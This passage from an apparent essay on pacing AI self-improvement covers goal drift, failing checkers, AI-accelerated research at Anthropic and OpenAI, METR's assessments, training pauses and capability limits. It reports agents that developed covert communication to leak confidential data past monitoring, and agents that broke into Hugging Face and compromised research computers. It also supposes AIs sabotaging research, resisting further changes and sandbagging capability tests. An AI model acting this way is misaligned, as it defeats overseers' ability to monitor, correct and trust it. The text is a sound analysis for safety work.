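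Simple repairs helped, but none restored the original level of safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's selection step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%.

Agents can also change together. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which agents with fixed weights developed covert ways to communicate through repeated feedback on their tasks. The agents leaked confidential information despite explicit restrictions and monitoring of their messages. Testing each agent separately could miss this behavior.

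### Checkers that fall behind

If test results go out of date, builders have to keep repeating the tests, and the checker has to improve as the system does. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to grasp. At first it mostly misses the object, so a sensor that detects lifting is a good measure of success. A better robot may lift the object every time but squeeze hard enough to damage it, and the sensor would still report success. The simulated robot's saved checker, described in the previous section, also counted failures as successes, and 91% of the later attempts it passed were failures.

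A checker can fail while other results look normal. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of a self-improving system that detects fake medical images, describes a five-character bug in the program that compared the system with and without each proposed change. Every comparison ended in a tie, and the rules let ties pass, so the system accepted every proposal for a full batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code, so the bug did not affect its scores. The researchers' remedy includes a test of the checker, which must reproduce at least 70% of the predictions already known to be correct before anyone relies on its results.

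*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a revised checker can't be judged only by its own standards, since accepting more changes doesn't show that it is better. Luo and colleagues add that a checker retrained on examples it selected may keep its blind spots, while one retrained only on recent failures may forget older ones. They recommend keeping some evidence fixed across versions, including known outcomes from old and new failures, and asking people to judge selected cases. Builders should also state which requirements remain the same. Adding a force sensor to the grasping robot gives a more accurate measure of the original aim, but redefining success to reward speed despite damage changes the aim.

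These methods work best when someone can eventually check the outcome, as with a damaged object. A change in an AGI's motives may have no visible effect until the AGI has a chance to act on it.

### Salib's argument that an AI would not want to improve itself

If preserving goals is difficult, an AI might have good reason to leave its own design alone. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI threatens its less capable predecessor for the same reasons it threatens people. The more capable AI may have different goals, and it will be better at pursuing them.

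Salib illustrates this with an AI that makes paper clips and considers building a better version of itself. If it copies an objective that rewards each system for its own paper clips, the new system becomes a competitor. It could instead make both systems serve exactly the same objective, or retrain itself under its existing one. But a system may learn a goal that accompanied success in training rather than the training objective itself. The first AI may have come to value bending metal into clips, while the improved one finds that casting works better and comes to value casting. The second AI does better on the original objective but wastes metal when judged by the first AI's actual goal. The first AI can't simply copy that goal into its successor either, because the goal is spread across billions of weights it can't interpret.

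Whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing that an improved version might not share its goals, making the improvements, and aligning the improved version with its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order because each is harder than the last. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If he is right, and if AIs have a say in the decision, an AI of roughly human ability would decline to improve itself until it had solved alignment, and progress would level off for a time.

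The argument is weakest for an AI that doesn't notice its goals are changing. Salib thinks AIs are unlikely to be able to improve themselves before they can recognize the risk, because deliberate self-improvement requires understanding one's own goals and how a better system might pursue others. He reports that GPT-4 could already explain the argument, but understanding the risk in general is different from noticing it in a particular change. The customer-service agent that began to favor refunds had no opportunity to refuse, because it never faced a decision about whether to change its goals.

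Self-improving agents often miss even simpler problems. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) measured how often agents' own checks raised an alarm after a change. In the video game Seaquest, the checks raised an alarm in 48% of the cases where the agent's program was failing and 23% of those where it still worked. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, they caught only 11% of failures. A general monitor caught 97% of the failures in Seaquest but also raised an alarm in 73% of the working cases. A drop in the score can reveal task failures like these, but an agent with altered goals may score well by its new standards.

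Small changes can also add up, even if the AI would accept each one. Suppose each rewrite alters a random 2% of an AI's decisions, and the AI rejects any rewrite that alters more than 5%. It would accept every rewrite, and after 50 of them about 64% of its decisions (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) would have been altered at least once. If it compared each new version with the original instead of the previous one, it would reject the third rewrite. But it would need a saved copy of the original, a good set of test decisions, and a reason to keep preferring its original goals to its current ones.

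Current agents have shown little of the reluctance that Salib predicts. Hope, the coding agent described in the previous section, routinely changed its own code, and the agent in Irregular's report retrained its own model without being asked. Salib's prediction is about AIs with human-level ability and stable goals of their own, so neither case refutes it, but both show that self-modification can begin well before a system has these traits.

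Even if Salib is right, the AI's caution might not help people control the pace, because they might be unable to end a pause once it began. An AI that recognized the risk would have a reason to accept a pause, but also a reason to oppose the next round of changes when its builders wanted one. Salib suggests that such AIs might obstruct human research on better models by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results.

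Salib's argument also does not cover AI systems that have no model of their own goals but help people build more capable AI. Salib considers these systems a serious danger, and they would have no reason of their own to stop helping.

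## When AI redesigns its successors instead of itself

A language model can help build a better model while its own weights and code stay the same, so a switch that blocks self-modification would not stop it. Its work may still make the next model arrive sooner. The pacing argument's fifth premise is that no other process redesigns the system while people control the switch, and AI-assisted research is the process most likely to make that premise false.

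In 2019, Drexler forecast that AI would take over AI research task by task, with some systems searching for network designs and others writing code or running tests. Improvement would be recursive because each advance would make later ones easier, but it would be spread across the research process, and no agent would have to rewrite itself. He considered this the most direct route to an intelligence explosion.

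A model whose A and U stay fixed only learns, by the definitions used so far. The laboratory around it does something more:

modelₙ₊₁ = Lab(modelₙ, people, computing power)

Each new model can have a different architecture and update rule, which the previous model helps to choose. The coupling measure C could be 0 for every model in the series, because none of them modifies itself, even if the laboratory could hardly redesign anything without them. Measuring how much a laboratory depends on its models would require comparing its progress with and without their help. No company has published such a comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

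### What Anthropic reported about its own research

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which Anthropic released in June 2026, reports that the company's language model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

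Coding is only part of research, so writing eight times as much code increases research output by less than eight times. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used standard economic models to estimate the increase. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the models Kwa tried imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

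Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its newest model in March, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to be cautious about surveys like this. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of judging one's own speed.

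Tests with fixed goals give firmer results. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that real training would speed up 52-fold. But the people and the models had the same task, and within a year the models went from roughly matching the people to far surpassing them.

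In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

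Anthropic's evidence on research judgment is weaker. Favaro and Clark collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful turn. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

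Anthropic had a commercial reason to present itself as close to self-improving AI. Fortune (2026) noted that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, published the essay while preparing to sell shares to the public. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing" in the essay, along with a lot of sincere belief. These criticisms are about motive and don't identify an error in the figures, but they make outside measurement more valuable.

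### METR's outside assessment

METR made such a measurement between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

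The team used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

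METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers reported "signs of life".

These estimates give a rough value of C for the whole laboratory. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would run at about 1.18 times the old rate. C is then 1 − 1.18/1.9, or about 0.38. With the same 80% share, C would be 0.27 at the bottom of METR's confidence interval and 0.51 at the top. So Anthropic might lose about two-fifths of its progress on these benchmarks if its researchers had to work without the AI help they have gained since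 2025, but blocking self-modification inside Claude would not have that effect.

Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Public models alone are also misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models rule this out. People who want to pace a takeoff would therefore need access to what laboratories use internally, months before the public sees it.

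### Why researchers speed up more than research does

Doubling a laboratory's progress requires much more than doubling its researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because better software makes that computing power go further. Suppose each of these contributes one unit of progress a year:

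1 from software + 1 from computing power = 2

If total progress doubles from 2 to 4 and computing power still contributes 1, software's contribution has to rise from 1 to 3, so software must advance three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because nobody knows the exact proportions.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, a simple model is

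software progress ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, software advances two to three times as fast only if labor becomes four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic today needs about a tenfold gain in labor productivity. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

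Other estimates of how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that five times as fast would be enough. It responds to Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about fortyfold if the survey's figure of four was right. The staff survey and METR's estimate are nearly consistent if fivefold is enough, but if it takes fortyfold, either the survey was far too low or something else caused much of the acceleration.

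Cotra warns that the process could compound quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in the same equation, each further doubling of software progress requires four times as much labor if computing power for experiments stays fixed. AI labor can grow much faster than a human workforce, because better models do more work and cheaper ones allow more copies. However, running more copies uses computing power that researchers also want for experiments. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, so it is hard to judge how much limited computing power would slow progress.

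### OpenAI's uneven agents

OpenAI has published similar measurements of its own research. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

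A second report followed in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the main results:

| Time a person would need | Agents succeeded in March | Agents succeeded in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers chose different tasks in the two months, so some of the improvement may come from better decisions about what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed in 75% of those that involved code for running finished models. The slowest steps set the overall pace, so an average of 46% doesn't mean that research takes about half as long.

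By October, agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. But they still needed a lot of direction. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. When OpenAI classified its agents' work using a list of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

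The most direct evidence of AI redesigning a successor comes from interviews with OpenAI researchers. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. These insights affect how the next model learns, which is the kind of change a switch on U is supposed to block. But no model changed its own U, and people decided what to adopt.

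### Carrying out research and choosing it

AI agents seem to be much better at the engineering in a research project than at answering its central question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research measure narrow tasks with results that are easy to check. In its two case studies, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

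Favaro and Clark think progress rarely depends mainly on original ideas, and if they are right, these failures are not reassuring. They argue that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. An AI that is good only at this would still speed up research, because people could spend nearly all their time choosing directions. METR's estimate supports their view, since Anthropic's progress seems to have accelerated well before its models could invent much on their own.

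Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress levels off, perhaps because judgment doesn't improve with more training or because chips and electricity run short. They consider this unlikely, since none of the abilities they measure has done so yet. They think the second is more likely, in which AI does most of the development work but people still set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems design and build their successors by themselves, and the pace depends almost entirely on computing power. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was at least a 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

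The pacing argument could work in the second future without any switch inside the models, because people would choose each redesign and could decline to make it. But they might approve more than they could examine. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude review every proposed change before merging. This is an improvement, since Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website. But it also means that a model checks the work of other models, and both may miss the same errors.

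In the third future, people could set the pace of development only by controlling computing power or stopping the whole process. Favaro and Clark also worry that the rare misbehavior of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as each model builds the next. They think aligned models might instead find new ways to keep their successors safe, or stop if they couldn't.

### Retraining as a brake

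A model that wants for nothing in ideas or computer code still takes time to train. Suppose a laboratory spends 100 days designing a model and then 100 days training it, for a cycle of 200 days. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the cycle is

100 ÷ 10 + 100 = 110 days

Design has become ten times as fast, but new models arrive only 1.8 times as often because the other steps still take 100 days. Even instant design could not make the cycle shorter than that. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and it applies to any process in which some steps don't speed up.

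The laboratory could also keep its old schedule and do ten times as much design work before each training run. New models would arrive no more often than before, but each would improve more on the last, because retraining limits only how often the weights can be replaced. A long training run gives people time to prepare tests for the next model, but a larger improvement makes the old tests less likely to be adequate.

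In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson estimates how much retraining would slow an AI that had fully automated AI research. His best guess is that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, training also has to take half as long. A sixth doubling would achieve that, because the laboratory could use it to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, in half the time, instead of a more capable model. Doubling the pace therefore takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

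Retraining has a larger effect if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If software had to double only once before the pace of progress doubled, retraining would raise that to two doublings, and acceleration would take twice as long. The argument also depends on a laboratory being able to finish training sooner by spreading it across more machines. If it can't, retraining slows acceleration more.

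Davidson also built a simple numerical model, which gives much longer delays. It starts on the day AI fully automates AI research, when software efficiency is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. It ends when capability becomes infinite, as in the fastest case of the growth model in "How much capability learning can add without redesign". The table shows how many months this takes.

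| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long with 100-day training runs, and about twice as long with 30-day runs. The first calculation gave only 20% because it assumed that laboratories would gradually shorten their runs as research sped up, so runs would already be short by the time automation was complete. In the numerical model, full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long.

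METR's results suggest that the gradual case is more realistic, since AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress without coming close to full automation. Retraining will provide less protection than the table suggests if laboratories respond by shortening their training runs, and more if they use their gains to train larger and more capable models over the same number of days. Competition could push them either way, because customers want both frequent releases and better models.

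### What would remove the brake

More efficient training could remove much of the delay. If training in the worked example also became ten times as fast, the cycle would fall from 110 days to 20. Laboratories have a strong incentive to pursue this because shorter runs also cost less.

AI systems can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Davidson mentions better prompts, better tool use, more efficient ways of running a model and perhaps further training of an existing one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, more than doubled a coding agent's score by rewriting its scaffold. If such gains come quickly and keep coming, a fast takeoff could happen between two training runs.

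A model that kept learning after release would further weaken the brake on takeoff. If researchers solved catastrophic forgetting, they could add each new ability to the existing weights instead of training a new model from scratch. Networks such as Hope, which learn how to update themselves, are one attempt to solve it. Success would bring self-modification back inside the model, where a switch could disable at least some of it.

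If design and training each take 100 days, a laboratory that designs its next model while the current one trains can finish a model every 100 days instead of every 200. Making design ten times as fast then doesn't shorten the cycle, because training still takes 100 days. But it leaves 90 days in which the same AI researchers can find further improvements.

Slow training delays a takeoff, but the research that makes models more capable also tends to make training faster. Nobody controls this delay the way builders would control a switch, so people who want to pace a takeoff need a control they can set themselves.

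### A threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

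This works somewhat like Yudkowsky's improvements counter, but for a laboratory instead of a program. It covers redesign by people, models or both, so it avoids the problem of deciding which changes count as self-modification, but what it measures is much harder to count. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the report's private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

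The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters for safety, but it shows how easily a company can cross such a threshold without announcing it. Counting expected acceleration is a sensible precaution, because by the time a doubling is measured, it may be too late to prepare.

The threshold also compares the present pace with the past one, which may have little to do with how fast people can keep up. A doubled pace could be manageable if the company also doubled its capacity for testing, and even an unchanged pace could be dangerous if it already left too little time. Each company also sets its own thresholds. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Google said Gemini 4 Argon, one of its newest models, had not reached the company's levels for automating and accelerating machine-learning research. FutureSearch put the chance that Google will report reaching one of those levels by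 the end of 2027 at about 30%.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has gone further and stopped some training. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and compromised OpenAI's own research computers. On July 20 the company shut down the service it ran training in, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, a pause it announced in August. Some other research continued under stronger controls.

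The best available evidence about what a partial pause does comes from OpenAI's data. On August 7, the company restricted Astra to more secure computers because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% on Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% on other models. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%.

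Researchers had found other uses for the machines. This is the risk described in the fifth premise: work on the restricted model slowed while work on other models sped up, and some of that work could help a successor. OpenAI suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how laboratories may use computing power freed by a control. A pause would slow a laboratory more reliably if it limited total computing use or reserved the freed machines for safety research. But safety research can also make models more useful, so under the second rule someone would have to decide which work counts as safety research.

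OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time the company stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed frontier training without live internet access, and it can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Both pauses were short and gave OpenAI time to repair its safeguards, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky wanted from a controlled ascent. A two-week pause adds 7% to a 200-day cycle of design and training, but it would add 70% to a 20-day cycle. As laboratories get faster, they lose more progress during a pause of the same length, so they may be less willing to pause just when it would help most.

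### Limits on capability

In late November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. This closely resembles the pacing argument's cycle of advance and pause, applied to an entire industry. The limits would apply however a model became capable, so a system that learned quickly without changing its architecture would also have to stop at them.

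Such an agreement needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n]

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, and OpenAI's records go back several years, so sudden progress would be visible in the figures.

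On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Such training rewards good results rather than accurate prediction of text, so it can make a model much better at research without lowering its perplexity.

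The experiments with self-rewriting agents support Kaplan. Those agents improved while their weights stayed frozen, so the underlying model's perplexity did not change. A limit on perplexity would slow improvements in pretraining but not the changes to scaffolds, tools and memory that self-modifying agents are best at making. Laboratories could also test what a whole agent can do, but Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and an agent might score below its ability if a high score would halt its development.

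### A coordinated slowdown

A company that adopts any of these controls alone puts itself at a disadvantage, so leading figures at both companies have asked for an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki made the same call and also asked for mandatory safety rules.

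Anthropic says a coordinated pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects it would join if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks that would mostly change which company was ahead.

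Verification is the hardest part. Favaro and Clark note that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that they use general-purpose equipment, and that anyone who cheated might gain the lead. Countries have built systems for checking arms agreements, but these took decades. A promise to pause once verification becomes possible also gives every company a reason to wait for the others, and it won't slow anyone down if verification remains impossible.

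Goertzel's more basic objection is that a verifiable pause works only if capability comes from large training runs. The capability of the leading language models still largely does, and inspectors who monitored the biggest data centers would cover most of the work that produces these models. But if a smaller system could make the important advances, those inspectors would miss them. Goertzel hopes to build such a system with Hyperon, whose programs can rewrite one another as it runs.

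Hyperon has not come close to the abilities of the largest models, but some evidence from language models also supports the objection. A full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about $22,000 and is far too small for anyone monitoring data centers to notice. It depended on models that companies had already trained at great expense, so a pause in large training runs would have limited what it could build on. But the pause would not have stopped the rewriting, and anyone with a copy of an open model's weights could continue that work in private.
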